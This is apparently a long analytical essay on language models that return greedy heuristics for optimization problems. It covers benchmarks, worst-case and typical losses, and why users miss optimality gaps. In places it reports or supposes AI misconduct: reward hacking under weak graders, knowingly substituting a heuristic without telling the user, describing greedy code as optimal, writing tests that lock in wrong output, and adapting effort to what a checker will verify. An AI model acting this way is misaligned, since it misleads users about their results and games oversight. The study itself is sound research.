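Many users don't know that their problem has a name. *A Knapsack by Any Other Name* (Duchnowski, Pavlick and Koller, 2025) tested whether this matters by presenting the same numbers in different words. In one version, the knapsack problem becomes a lemonade stand with 50 litres to sell, where one customer offers 60 for 10 litres, another 100 for 20 litres and a third 120 for 30 litres. These are items A, B and C from the three-item knapsack, and the best choice is still B and C.

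They also inverted each problem. In the inverted knapsack, the goal is to choose items that weigh at least a given amount and are worth as little as possible. With the same three items and a minimum weight of 10, the answer is A, the item that the original solution leaves out, so the two versions are equally hard.

The researchers did this for the knapsack problem, the travelling salesman problem and graph colouring, which means finding the fewest colours needed so that no two connected points share one. In one prompt, they told the model to write Python code that passes the problem to Gurobi. The table gives the percentage of random instances that this approach solved optimally. The disguised column shows the average across three disguises.

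| Model | Problem | Textbook | Disguised | Inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Graph colouring | 56.0 | 12.2 | 14.7 |
| GPT-4o | Knapsack | 89.3 | 81.8 | 88.7 |
| GPT-4o | Travelling salesman | 86.0 | 48.9 | 75.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Graph colouring | 91.3 | 97.1 | 51.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Knapsack | 98.0 | 99.3 | 98.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Travelling salesman | 82.0 | 76.4 | 71.3 |

Disguising the problems greatly worsened GPT-4o's results but had little effect on those of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that often named the underlying problem before solving it. Failure to recognize the problem can't be the whole explanation, though, because the gap persisted in most conditions when the researchers added a sentence naming the textbook problem that the task resembled.

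This paired experiment measures performance and gives less evidence about heuristics, because its percentages count a crash, a broken constraint and a suboptimal answer as the same failure. Duchnowski and colleagues also read 100 of DeepSeek-R1's failures with solver code. The causes they list are extra output that broke the format (41%), Python errors (32%) and mistakes in copying the problem's data (20%). They don't list a switch to a greedy rule.

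Their evidence of greedy behaviour comes from models that answered in text without running code. On random knapsack instances, GPT-4o solved 48% when told to think step by step, while a greedy program that packs by value per unit of weight solved 75%. The researchers then built a second set of instances that this greedy program gets wrong. GPT-4o fell to 18%, but its solver code reached 92%, about the same as before. They read the drop as further evidence that the models mostly follow a greedy strategy when they reason in words. But a model that followed this exact rule would have scored zero, and the new instances may be harder for any informal method. The experiment also doesn't test whether a model that reasons greedily in text writes greedy code.

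### Do weak graders teach models to write heuristics?

Developers train coding models partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes a program, a grader runs it on tests, and training makes programs like the successful ones more likely. A grader that checks only the constraints would give the 12-hour assignment of Ana, Ben and Cal the same reward as the 9-hour one. A grader that compares answers with the optimum can still reward a heuristic if it tests only a few inputs. Copilot's box-packing program found the minimum on 75.4% of random inputs, so it would pass three such tests about 43% of the time and ten about 6% of the time.

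Sparse tests are common in code training and evaluation. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) reports that 60% of the programs that pass the tests in APPS, a widely used collection of coding problems, are wrong. A 2026 audit by Rajan found that 25% to 28.5% of the tasks it examined in two public benchmarks accept at least one wrong solution.

Equal reward doesn't by itself favour the heuristic. It does so when exact programs fail more often, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model writes eight programs for one problem, of which four are greedy and four attempt an exact search. Two of the exact programs run out of time. GRPO, a common training method, compares each program with the average of its group, and a simplified version of the calculation gives these scores:

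| Grader | Average reward | Each greedy program (4) | Each exact program that finished (2) | Each exact program that timed out (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks constraints only | 0.75 | +0.25 | +0.25 | −0.75 |
| Checks for the optimum | 0.25 | −0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 |

With the weak grader, the greedy programs score +1 in total and the exact ones −1, so training moves the model toward greedy code. With the strong grader, the totals are reversed. If all four exact programs had finished, the weak grader would have given all eight programs the same reward, and training would not have moved the model toward either kind. The training explanation therefore depends on how unreliable the model's exact code is before training.

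The experimental evidence is mixed. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports that when problems with weak tests were mixed into a code model's training set, its accuracy on a separate test set dropped suddenly midway through training. The paper suggests that the model may have learned to ignore unusual cases or to write brute-force programs that are too slow. Learning to write brute-force programs would be a shift away from heuristics, because brute-force search is usually exact. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) also links sparse tests to faulty code that earns reward and to worse models afterwards, citing earlier work.

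Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, ran the cleanest experiment and found much less damage. He trained copies of a small model on the same 250 short Python exercises, rewarding one group using the exercises' original tests, about three per exercise, and the other using about 105 automatically generated tests. He chose the main comparison and its threshold before seeing the results. After 400 training steps, the models trained on the stronger tests scored only 0.20 percentage points higher on exercises neither group had seen, and the largest plausible gap was 0.75 points.

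The weak tests did reward bad code. On the exercises whose tests a check before training had flagged as weak, 46% of the rewarded programs failed the stronger tests. Zhang audited every such program in the main model family and judged about 48% to be wrong. The rest had mostly failed because of faults in the stronger tests. But the share of wrongly rewarded programs didn't grow during training, and the untrained models were already making most of the same errors. He concludes that training with the weak tests left existing mistakes in place, and he finds no sign that it introduced new ones.

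For heuristics, that would mean a weak grader leaves a model's greedy habits in place but doesn't create them. The result comes from short training runs on models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, far below the scale of commercial systems. Zhang also cites controlled arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues in which systematic grading errors of this kind could make training collapse. None of these studies focused on optimization problems or examined how the developers of GPT-5.3-Codex or Gemini 3.1 Pro trained those models. It is well documented that deployed graders accept wrong programs, but the link to greedy solvers remains an inference.

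### Can the model write the exact method?

A complete search written by hand must cover every case, avoid discarding the best one and finish in reasonable time. A greedy loop only has to make one pass through the data. Inability is therefore a plausible cause when no solver is available. It is less plausible when a solver is at hand, because the code is short. Here is a full version of the solver function that the earlier fallback example called:

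```python
def solve_with_cp_sat(cost):
    model, n = cp_model.CpModel(), range(len(cost))
    x = {(i, j): model.new_bool_var("") for i in n for j in n}
    for k in n:
        model.add_exactly_one(x[k, j] for j in n)   # one job each
        model.add_exactly_one(x[i, k] for i in n)   # one person each
    model.minimize(sum(cost[i][j] * x[i, j] for i in n for j in n))
    solver = cp_model.CpSolver()
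    if solver.solve(model) != cp_model.OPTIMAL:
        raise RuntimeError("No proven optimum")
    return solver.objective_value     # 9
```

The function is only a few lines longer than the greedy loop, and a single call does all the searching. Other problems need more rules, such as those that stop a routing solver from returning several small loops instead of one round trip.

Ability also varies between models. When told to use Gurobi, GPT-4o solved 86% of Duchnowski and colleagues' textbook travelling salesman instances, while Llama-3.1-70B solved 15%. If either model answered the same textbook problem with a nearest-city rule, inability would be a reasonable explanation for Llama but a poor one for GPT-4o.

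Sometimes a model attempts an exact method, but a mistake in one function removes the guarantee of an optimal answer. A* is a search algorithm that ranks partial routes by the distance covered so far plus an estimate of the distance left. It is guaranteed to find the shortest route only if the estimate is never too high, because an overestimate can make the search pass over the best route and return a worse one. *Can Vibe Coding Beat Graduate CS Students?* (2025), a tournament between delivery-planning programs written by students and by language models, reports that leading models struggled to write a valid estimate. Such a program still has the structure of an exact method, so the error looks like a coding mistake.

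A failed attempt doesn't prove that a model can't write the algorithm, either. When Narula and colleagues told GPT-5 to act as a computer science professor, it tried an advanced method for Fibonacci numbers in four of five runs, and all four programs failed the tests. When they asked for that method by name, all five programs passed.

### Mistake, default or knowing shortcut

A model can produce a greedy program in at least three ways. In a **mistake**, it treats the greedy rule as exact. In a **default**, it writes a common kind of program for this sort of task, regardless of whether that program is exact. In a **knowing shortcut**, it has information that the method can miss the optimum, but uses it anyway and doesn't tell the user. All three can produce identical code, such as the greedy `assign` function with the docstring "Return the minimum total hours", so the code alone can't establish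 intent.

The text around the code sometimes helps explain why a model wrote a heuristic. In the delivery tournament, the researchers explicitly asked for the optimal solution, but some of the resulting programs used only one vehicle from a fleet. The model had identified the inefficiency and suggested letting a vehicle make several pickups before a delivery as a possible improvement, so at least this limitation was not a simple mistake. The user got a hint of the substitution, but the model presented a shortfall against the request as an optional extra.

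A reasoning trace, the text some models produce before they answer, could provide similar evidence. If the trace includes the fact that the greedy rule can fail but the answer describes the result as optimal, the model had the relevant information and withheld it. A trace with no mention of the problem is harder to interpret, because it is consistent with both a mistake and a default, and traces may omit things that affected the answer.

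Asking the model afterwards gives weaker evidence, because a model that correctly says its loop isn't exact may have worked that out only when asked. Its judgment may also be poor. In an exploratory test, Zhang found that two leading models were weak at recognizing errors in their own wrong programs that had passed sparse tests.

Repeated, paired experiments would separate the explanations better. One could require the model to state in one sentence, before it writes any code, whether its method guarantees the optimum. If it often answers "no" and then writes greedy code anyway, misunderstanding isn't the main problem. Another could tell the model in half the runs that a solver will check its answers for optimality, and in the other half that only the constraints will be checked. If the greedy code is an honest mistake, it should appear about equally often in both halves. If it is much more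 common when only the constraints will be checked, the model is adapting its effort to the check. Recording what the model tells the user would also show whether it discloses this.

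## How far from the optimum can the delivered answer be?

A greedy routine is provably exact for some problems and misses the optimum by 2% or 25% on ordinary data for others. For still other problems, there is no limit to how bad its answer can be.

### Problems that a greedy rule solves exactly

Suppose a hall can host one event at a time, and its manager wants to accept as many bookings as possible. Computer scientists call this problem interval scheduling. The manager can accept the maximum number by repeatedly choosing the booking that ends earliest and rejecting any that overlap it. Given requests for 9–12, 11–13 and 12–15, this rule accepts the first and the last. A rule that accepts the shortest booking first takes 11–13, which blocks the other two.

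The proof is an exchange argument. The greedy rule's first event can replace the first event in any timetable with the most events possible, because it ends no later and so causes no overlap, and the number of events stays the same. The same swap works for the second event, the third and so on, until the timetable contains every event the greedy rule chose. No other event can remain, because the greedy rule would have accepted it too.

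This argument holds only if every booking counts equally. If the manager wants the most rent, and a meeting from 9 to 10 pays 20 while a wedding from 9 to 17 pays 2,000, the rule accepts the meeting and turns the wedding away. A short dynamic program solves the rent version exactly, so a model that reuses the familiar greedy code misses the optimum unnecessarily.

Mathematicians have a general condition under which a greedy rule is exact. Call a set of items allowed if it obeys the problem's rules. The allowed sets form a matroid if they have two properties:

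- Removing items from an allowed set always leaves an allowed set.
- Whenever one allowed set has more items than another, some item from the larger set can join the smaller one without breaking a rule.

When the allowed sets of items form a matroid, a program that takes items from most to least valuable, skipping any that would break a rule, always reaches the highest total value. If every subset of an allowed set is allowed but the sets don't form a matroid, some choice of values makes that program miss that total. Sets of network links that contain no loop form a matroid, which is why greedy algorithms find minimum spanning trees.

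In the three-item knapsack, lowering the weight limit is enough to make the condition fail. With a limit of 50, any two items fit but all three don't, so the sets that fit form a matroid. Packing by value takes C and B and reaches the optimum of 220, while packing by value per unit of weight falls short. With a limit of 30, A and B fit together, but C fits only by itself. Neither A nor B can be added to C, so the second property fails. Packing by value now takes C for 120, while packing by value per unit of weight takes A and B for the optimum of 160. Each rule is optimal at only one of the two limits, and a reader can't tell from the code which case applies.

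### Worst cases

An inexact rule's approximation ratio is the largest factor by which its answer can miss the optimum on any input. For each of seven common rules, the table gives a small example where it fails, along with the rule's worst case.

| Problem | Greedy rule | Small example | Rule | Optimum | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knapsack | Most value per unit of weight first | Limit 100; one item weighs 1 and is worth 2, the other weighs 100 and is worth 100 | 2 | 100 | No limit |
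| Coin change | Largest coin first | Coins 1, 3, 4; pay 6 | 3 coins | 2 coins | No limit |
| Bin packing | Next fit: fill one box at a time | Boxes of 10; items 5, 1, 5, 1, … (ten of each) | 10 boxes | 6 boxes | Less than 2 × optimum |
| Bin packing | First-fit decreasing: heaviest item first, into the first box with room | Boxes of 10; items 4, 4, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 boxes | 2 boxes | 11/9 × optimum + 2/3 |
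| Scheduling on m machines | Longest job first, onto the machine that is free soonest | 2 machines; jobs of 3, 3, 2, 2, 2 hours | 7 hours | 6 hours | (4/3 − 1/(3m)) × optimum |
| Set cover, n districts | Site that covers the most uncovered districts first | Sites cover {1, 2, 4, 5}, {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6} | 3 sites | 2 sites | ln n × optimum, rounded up |
| Round trip through N towns | Nearest unvisited town next | Towns at kilometres −15, −3, 0, 2 and 8 of one road, starting at 0 | 56 km | 46 km | ½(⌈log₂ N⌉ + 1) × optimum |

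In the knapsack example, the greedy rule packs the tiny item first, and the valuable one no longer fits. Increasing the valuable item's weight and value along with the weight limit makes the loss as large as one likes. If the program also considers the most valuable single item and returns the better of the two answers, it always gets at least half the optimum, provided every item fits in the bag on its own. This is because, in the relaxation where items can be cut, the best packing is everything the greedy rule packs before the first item that doesn't fit, plus part of that item. The optimum therefore can't exceed the combined value of the greedy packing and that whole item, so one of the two must be worth at least half the optimum.

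The greedy coin rule can do worse when the coins are larger. With coins of 1, 10 and 11, it makes 20 from one 11 and nine 1s, using ten coins where two 10s would do.

Copilot's box-packing loop uses next fit and found the minimum on 754 of 1,000 random inputs. Next fit opens a new box only when the next item doesn't fit in the current one, so any two neighbouring boxes together hold more than one box's capacity, and the total is always less than twice the minimum. First-fit decreasing has a much better worst case. By the formula in the table, it never uses more than 110 boxes when 90 are enough, and Dósa proved in 2007 that the formula can't be improved.

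The set-cover rule applies to problems such as choosing ambulance stations so that every district has one nearby. If the best plan needs k sites, at least one of them covers 1/k or more of the districts still uncovered at any step. The greedy heuristic picks the site that covers the most uncovered districts, so each choice leaves at most 1 − 1/k of them. With n districts, none remain uncovered after k × ln n choices, rounded up. For a thousand districts, this limit is about seven times the minimum number of sites.

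For round trips, Rosenkrantz, Stearns and Lewis (1977), in *An Analysis of Several Heuristics for the Traveling Salesman Problem*, proved that the nearest-neighbour rule's ratio to the optimum grows at most logarithmically with the number of towns, and that on some maps it does grow that fast. The guarantee holds only if the direct route between two towns is never longer than a detour, a condition that air fares often break. Johnson and McGeoch (1997), in *The Traveling Salesman Problem*, cite a theorem that without this condition no fast heuristic can guarantee a ratio within even an exponentially large bound, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

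### Typical losses

A worst-case ratio describes the worst possible input, and a user's data may look nothing like it. *A Generalized Bound on LPT Sequencing* (1976) makes this objection to Graham's bound in the scheduling row, calling it less informative than one would like because it rests largely on a single pathological example.

The scheduling loss depends on the data. The greedy schedule is at most p × (1 − 1/m) longer than the optimum, where p is the length of the job that finishes last and m is the number of machines. Every machine was busy until that job started, or the rule would have started it sooner. The total work is therefore at least m times that job's starting time, plus p, and even a perfect schedule takes at least 1/m of that total. In the table's example, p is 2 hours and m is 2, so the loss can be at most 1 hour, which is the actual loss. If two machines each run for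 eight hours and the last job takes 10 minutes, the loss is at most 5 minutes, or about 1%.

The coin rule also does much better on average than in its worst case. With coins of 1, 3 and 4, it uses one coin too many for the amounts 6, 10, 14 and so on, and is optimal for all others. Over every amount from 1 to 100, it uses 1,325 coins where 1,301 are enough, or 1.8% too many. The excess falls from 50% at the amount 6 to 4% at 98.

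Johnson and McGeoch report large-scale measurements for tours. Nobody knew the shortest tour for the largest maps, so they compared each result with the Held–Karp bound, a lower limit on tour length that comes from a relaxation. On random maps the optimum is about 0.7% above this bound, so the percentages below are close to the true gaps from the optimum. The shortest-link rule in the table repeatedly adds the shortest link that can still be part of a tour. The Clarke–Wright rule starts with a separate return trip from one hub to each city, then merges trips, starting with the merge that saves the most distance.

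| Rule | Random map, 100 cities | Random map, 1,000,000 cities | Random distances, 100 cities | Random distances, about 31,600 cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke–Wright | 9.2% | 12.2% | 270% | 5,620% |
| Shortest link first | 19.5% | 14.2% | 100% | 280% |
| Nearest neighbour | 25.6% | 23.3% | 130% | 410% |

The guarantee for a million cities is that a nearest-neighbour tour is at most 10.5 times as long as the optimum, but measured tours are less than 25% longer than the optimum. On 15 large real-map problems from a public collection, nearest neighbour averages roughly 26% above a lower bound on the optimum. Worst-case guarantees also don't predict which rules do best in practice. Some simple rules are guaranteed to stay within twice the optimum, but Johnson and McGeoch leave them out of their tests because rules with weaker guarantees find better tours in less time.

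In the right-hand columns, each distance is an independent random number, so a detour is often shorter than the direct route. Clarke–Wright is the best of the three rules on maps and by far the worst on this data, which shows how much an average can mislead. Johnson and McGeoch see no practical use for such data, but travel costs with odd gaps and discounts would be closer to it than map distances are. In a later chapter, *Experimental Analysis of Heuristics for the STSP*, they call theory a useful initial guide and expect the most valuable information to come from tests on relevant data.

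A tour 25% longer than the optimum is also far worse than a user has to accept. Local search typically brings tours within 3% to 4% of the optimum, and the best classical version within 1% to 2%. Exact solvers of the mid-1990s could handle most problems of up to 100 cities within a few minutes on a workstation. A program that returns a nearest-neighbour tour for 100 deliveries today wastes about a fifth of the driving distance to save very little computing time.

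### Stopping in the wrong valley

In global optimization, the loss depends on where the search starts. Suppose a machine has a dial x that runs from −5 to 5, and its running cost in euros per hour is

c(x) = 20 + x² + 10(1 − cos 2πx)

The cosine term adds a ripple to a smooth bowl, which gives the curve eleven local minima, close to the whole numbers from −5 to 5. The table shows where a search that moves downhill in small steps ends up from each of six starting points.

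| Start | Stops near | Cost per hour | Excess over the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 20.00 | 0% |
| 1.3 | 0.99 | 20.99 | 5% |
| 2.3 | 1.99 | 23.98 | 20% |
| 3.3 | 2.98 | 28.95 | 45% |
| 4.3 | 3.98 | 35.92 | 80% |
| 4.8 | 4.97 | 44.87 | 124% |

Neither x² nor the ripple can be negative, so the cost is never below 20. The cost equals 20 at x = 0, so 20 is the minimum.

The central valley covers about a tenth of the dial, so ten random starts all miss it about 35% of the time. If the machine has five dials, each adding its own copy of x² + 10(1 − cos 2πx), only about one random start in 100,000 leads to the optimum.

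The percentages also depend on how much unavoidable cost the objective includes. If fixed costs were 200 euros an hour instead of 20, the worst stopping point would be only 12% above the optimum, but the user would still waste 24.87 euros every hour. When most of the objective is unavoidable cost, a small percentage gap can be a large share of the cost that the decision controls.

### Heuristics that models design well

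A heuristic written by a language model can also be excellent, and that is enough when an application doesn't need a proof of optimality. Many applications don't, according to Da Ros, Di Gaspero and colleagues (2025) in *Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization*.

The strongest evidence comes from *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (Baek, 2026), which covers three kinds of operations research (OR) problem: how much stock to order, which queue a server should work on next, and which products to offer customers. Each prompt gave a full mathematical description without suggesting a method. The model could run Python for up to an hour on the stock and queueing problems, but had no optimization solver. In one setting, it received the numbers for a single problem and returned a solution. In the other, it received a description of a class of problems and returned one program,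 which had 30 seconds to solve each case. The prompts did not require an exact method, so a heuristic was a fair answer.

On average, GPT-5.6 Sol came within 0.1% of the best published method or beat it in all ten classes and both settings. The comparison was demanding because Baek chose the best competing method separately for each case, including exact solutions where they existed. On inventory problems with delivery delays too long for an exact solution, the model's single program achieved costs 2.5% to 4.1% lower than the best tuned rule did.

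That program decides how much stock a shop should order when orders arrive several periods later and any sale the shop can't fill is lost. It estimates how much stock will remain just before the new order arrives and how uncertain that estimate is. It then orders enough to reach a target level, plus a safety margin that grows with the uncertainty. Most of this comes from an existing policy. Baek isolated the new part, the safety margin, and found that it lowered costs by 0.447% on average.

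Baek proves no guarantees for these programs and can't rule out that the model saw the benchmarks in training. A perfect score is also weaker than a proof. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's program for a product-selection problem found the known optimum on all 628 test cases, although it combines greedy starts with local search and is exact only for easy cases. All 628 cases contained just two distinct patterns of customer preference, which makes the optimum easy to find. A shop with more varied customers would get an answer from the same program without knowing whether it was optimal.

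Older agents did well on a wider range of problems. *CO-Bench* (Sun, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested models from early 2025 on 36 problems, mostly from a long-standing public library. Each program had 10 seconds per case, too little to solve most of them exactly. The score is the ratio between the program's value and the optimal or best-known value, with zero for invalid answers. The best agent, which repeatedly revised its programs using test scores, reached 0.842. Established solvers selected and tuned by the researchers reached 0.797, and the best model working in a single attempt reached 0.651. Because invalid answers score zero, 0.842 doesn't mean an average loss of 16%. The best agent came within 1% of the reference value on 45% of answers, and the solvers did so on 39%.

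On three of the problems, the agents' programs beat the best-known solutions, so those solutions were not optimal. Nobody knows how much better an answer could be.

The same uncertainty affects *FrontierOR*, whose problems are much larger. Its reference is Gurobi's result after at most an hour, and 52.3% of these results are not proven optimal, with a median gap of 24.3%. Claude Fable 5, the strongest of twelve models, returned valid answers on 69% of cases in a single attempt, and answers within 1% of Gurobi's on 60%. Its valid answers were therefore usually about as good as the reference. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 34% and 29%. The task probably explains the contrast with its results in Baek's study, since *FrontierOR* describes each problem in prose and, apart from fixing crashes, doesn't let the model experiment before it submits a program.

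On the 50 hardest tasks, agents had 20 attempts to improve a program, using its score on one large case. The best system then matched Gurobi's quality to within 1%, while running at least as fast, on 98% of the cases used for improvement but on 78% of the other cases of the same tasks. On 7 of the 50 tasks, the revised program did worse on the other cases than the original. A heuristic's quality on one dataset is therefore imperfect evidence of its quality on another.

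All of these scores depend on a reference that researchers computed or collected beforehand. Someone with a new staff rota has no such number.

### What the gap costs

Baek's results also show how much a heuristic adds to operating costs when an exact method was feasible. The operations are simulated, but the costs of both methods are known. In one stock problem, keeping a unit for one period costs 1, losing a sale costs 9, and orders take two periods to arrive. Each model wrote programs for the whole class of problems, and the table shows the average cost per period under the ordering rules from those programs.

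| Ordering rule | Cost per period | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| Exact optimum | 6.09 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol's program | 6.10 | 0.1% |
| GPT-5.4's program | 6.27 | 2.9% |
| GPT-5.1's program | 10.91 | 79% |

Dynamic programming solves problems of this size in about ten seconds or less. GPT-5.1 came within 0.1% of the optimum when it was given the numbers for this one problem. The 79% loss appeared only when it had to write a program for the whole class of problems.

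A more capable model had the same trouble when the description became too general. Baek asked GPT-5.6 Sol for a program to control one small type of network with two servers and two queues. It wrote a dynamic program whose holding cost, the cost of keeping jobs waiting, was within 0.003% of the optimum. Baek then described a much broader class that included this network, with up to 7 servers and 21 queues. The model returned a generic scoring rule whose holding cost on the same small network was 98.2% above the optimum. On six other small networks, the generic rule's holding cost was 2.8% to 82.7% above the optimum, while programs written for each specific type came within 0.01%.

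## Why do users rarely notice that the optimality gap is missing?

A user can quickly check that a schedule breaks no rules, but checking whether a better one exists can be as hard as solving the problem from scratch. Most users don't know the optimum, and a greedy routine doesn't return a bound they could compare the schedule to instead.

### Checking the rules and checking for something better

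To confirm that a round trip is valid, a program checks in one pass through the list that each town appears exactly once. To confirm that the trip is the shortest, the program has to rule out every shorter one. Papadimitriou and Steiglitz (1977), in *On the Complexity of Local Search for the Traveling Salesman Problem*, proved that recognizing a suboptimal tour is NP-complete. This means that a correct "yes" is quick to confirm, but a fast way of finding the answer would also solve a huge class of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Any shorter tour proves that a tour is suboptimal, but nobody knows a comparably short proof of optimality that works for every shortest tour.

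Suppose a traveller knows a route by road that visits each of 20 towns once, but no road links the last town to the first. Papadimitriou and Steiglitz first showed that deciding in general whether a round trip by road exists that visits each town once is NP-complete, even when the one-way route is known.

Suppose the distance between two towns is 1 if a road links them and 2 otherwise. The known route uses 19 roads, and no road links its two ends, so returning to the start gives a tour of length 21. Any shorter tour must have length 20 and use only roads. A fast way to tell whether the tour of length 21 is optimal would therefore solve the road puzzle.

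Checking only whether a tour is close to the optimum can be just as hard. If each missing link has length 4, the known tour has length 23, and any tour that beats it has length 20. The known tour is then either optimal or 15% too long, so a fast test for "more than 10% above the optimum" would also solve the puzzle. Papadimitriou and Steiglitz proved that the test is just as hard for every percentage. This second result applies only when a detour can be shorter than the direct trip. They note that when detours are never shorter, fast algorithms can guarantee a tour at most 50% longer than the shortest. The first result holds even then, since distances of 1 and 2 never make a detour shorter.

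De Biasi (2014) proved the first result again in *Minimal TSP Tour is coNP-Complete*, after someone asked about it on a website for theoretical computer scientists. He learned only after publishing that the 1977 paper already contained a proof.

These results describe the worst case, and exact solvers prove many tours optimal in practice. For easier problems, a short proof of optimality always exists. In the assignment of Ana, Ben and Cal, subtract 2 hours from every entry in Ana's row, 2 from Ben's and 4 from Cal's. Then add 1 to every entry for job 1 and subtract 2 from every entry for job 3.

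| | Job 1 | Job 2 | Job 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Ben | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Cal | 0 | 5 | 3 |

Every complete assignment uses one entry from each row and one from each column, so these changes lower every total by exactly 9. No entry is negative after them, so no assignment could have taken less than 9 hours. The greedy loop produces only the number 12, while exact methods for the assignment problem can also produce these adjustments, which anyone can check by hand.

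### Why ordinary tests miss the fault

Programmers usually test code on inputs whose answers they know. Copilot's box-packing loop found the minimum on 75.4% of the random inputs that Catir and colleagues used. If a tester draws inputs of the same kind, the loop passes n tests in a row with probability 0.754ⁿ. The table gives these probabilities for the loop and for two better heuristics with invented success rates.

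| Inputs on which the heuristic finds the optimum | Passes 5 tests | Passes 10 tests | Passes 20 tests | Tests needed for a 95% chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75.4% | 24% | 6% | 0.4% | 11 |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 59 |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 299 |

Ten random tests would usually show that Copilot's loop is not optimal, if the tester knew the minimum number of boxes for each test. Catir and colleagues found those minimums by exhaustive search, but a user who already had a program that did this would not need Copilot's.

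Most people write small tests they can solve in their heads, and small tests are easier to pass. With one or two items, the box-packing loop is never wrong. With three, it fails only if the middle item fits with neither of its neighbours but the outer two fit together, as with 3, 8 and 3 in boxes of 10. This requires the middle item to be the heaviest, so a tester who lists three items in ascending or descending order of weight never sees a failure. If each weight is equally likely to be anything up to the capacity of a box, the loop fails on one three-item input in twelve and passes five such tests about 65% of the time.

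Some checks don't test for optimality. *OptimAI* (2025) describes a system that uses language models to turn a problem in ordinary words into solver code. One of its prompts asks a model to write a program that returns "correct" if the solution follows the constraints. Such a program would accept the 12-hour assignment, which follows all of its constraints.

Tests can also inherit the fault from the code. *AI-driven Software Development* (2026) warns that code and tests written in the same model context may share assumptions or errors. For example, if a user asks an assistant to add tests for the greedy `assign` function, the assistant may run the function and use its output as the expected result.

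```python
def test_assign():
    assert assign(cost) == 12
```

The test always passes with the greedy loop. If someone later replaces the loop with an exact method, the new function returns 9 and the test fails, so the correction looks like a bug.

*The Kitchen Loop* (2026) recommends tests that compare results with a ground truth that the code's author cannot fake. Nobody then has to read the code, because it doesn't matter how the program reached the result. This works well when the ground truth is available, as when a payroll program must reproduce last month's payslips. For an optimizer, the ground truth is the optimum, which is usually what the user wanted the program to find.

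### What the user sees

The user sees a number and a plan that looks reasonable. Suppose a manager has been assigning the three jobs by hand, and they take 15 hours. The manager can see that the greedy program's 12-hour plan saves a fifth of the time. The optimal plan would have saved another three hours, but the manager will see no sign of that during the week.

Users notice a broken constraint much faster than a suboptimal plan. If a plan sends a worker to a job they aren't qualified for, the worker complains. If a delivery tour is 25% longer than the optimum, the vans still arrive, and the extra driving looks like ordinary driving. Users therefore give plenty of feedback on feasibility and almost none on optimality.

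The output's format doesn't help users notice the problem either. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the models' plain Python programs were the most likely to return a wrong answer in the right format, so users without a checker would have seen only a well-formed answer.

Even code that calls an exact solver may print only a number. *Learning to Model Optimization Problems from Solver Outcomes* (2026) describes a way to train models to write optimization programs, using the solver's result as feedback. Its prompt template has the model end each program by printing the best value if the problem has an optimal solution and "No Best Solution" otherwise. This suits an automatic grader, which needs one number to compare. But the program prints no bound, and neither output fits a search that stopped early with a good but unproven answer. If models learn to write code this way, their users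 will have to ask for the bound.

### Does the accompanying text mention the heuristic?

A user who doesn't read the code depends on the assistant's description of it. The best large-scale evidence on how well such descriptions match the code comes from pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project that others can review before accepting. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) examined 23,247 pull requests by five AI agents. It scored each description on whether its length suited the amount of changed code, whether the kinds of files it mentioned had changed, and whether its wording fitted the type of task.

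By this score, 1.7% of the descriptions clearly conflicted with the code. The share ranged from 0.4% for Devin, a coding agent, to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. Gong and colleagues had two people label 600 descriptions by hand. The score flagged about 55% of the clear mismatches they found, and about a quarter of its flags were false positives.

The score would almost certainly miss a false claim of optimality. For example, if the greedy `assign` function were described as "adds an optimizer that returns the minimum total hours", the description would have a suitable length, wording that fits the task, and no mention of unchanged files. The 1.7% is therefore very weak evidence of how often a description hides a heuristic.

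The researchers then sorted 432 partial or complete mismatches by type. In 45.4% of them, the description included changes that were not in the code, and in 22.0% it left out significant changes. A greedy loop described as an exact solver resembles the first type, since the described method is not in the code.

Reviewers accepted only 28.3% of the flagged pull requests, against 80.0% of the others. This difference may not show that reviewers notice when text and code disagree, because Copilot produced 234 of the 406 flagged requests, and reviewers accepted only 3.4% of Copilot's. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check for an empty list of changes and for markers such as "[WIP]" (work in progress). Such faults are much easier to notice than a greedy rule inside working code.

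*Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) uses text-similarity measures to compare descriptions written by agents and by people. Agents were better at describing individual commits (the small saved steps of a change), while people were better at summarizing whole pull requests. Similarity scores are also a poor way to check claims of optimality, because "finds a low-cost schedule" and "finds the lowest-cost schedule" have nearly the same wording.

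The closest evidence for optimization itself is the benchmark by Fu and colleagues, who found that agents' reports do not always match their programs. They argue that scoring only the final value, as is usual, hides such errors because a wrong model can reach a reasonable value by coincidence.

No published study appears to have counted how often an assistant tells the user that its solver code is a heuristic. In individual cases, ChatGPT correctly labelled its greedy and exact backpack routines for Tafakkori, but DeepSeek-V3.2 left only a code comment when its chess program fell back on an invented path.

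### How people check AI-written code

Most professional programmers say they check AI-written code. In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development*, Jahan, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 137 software professionals in Bangladesh in June 2026, and 89.8% said they regularly verify such code. Manual review was the most common method, used by 78.1%, and fewer used automated testing. The respondents were volunteers recruited through social media and professional networks, and people tend to overstate their diligence in surveys.

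Whether users notice the missing gap depends more on what they look for in a review than on whether they review the code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed about 200 developers and found that 63% compared the output of AI agents with the requirements, 56% inspected the changed lines, and 53% said they concentrated on understanding the approach behind the changes. The last check is the most likely to expose a greedy loop, but almost half of the developers did not report it. In addition, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the amount of code that agents produce.

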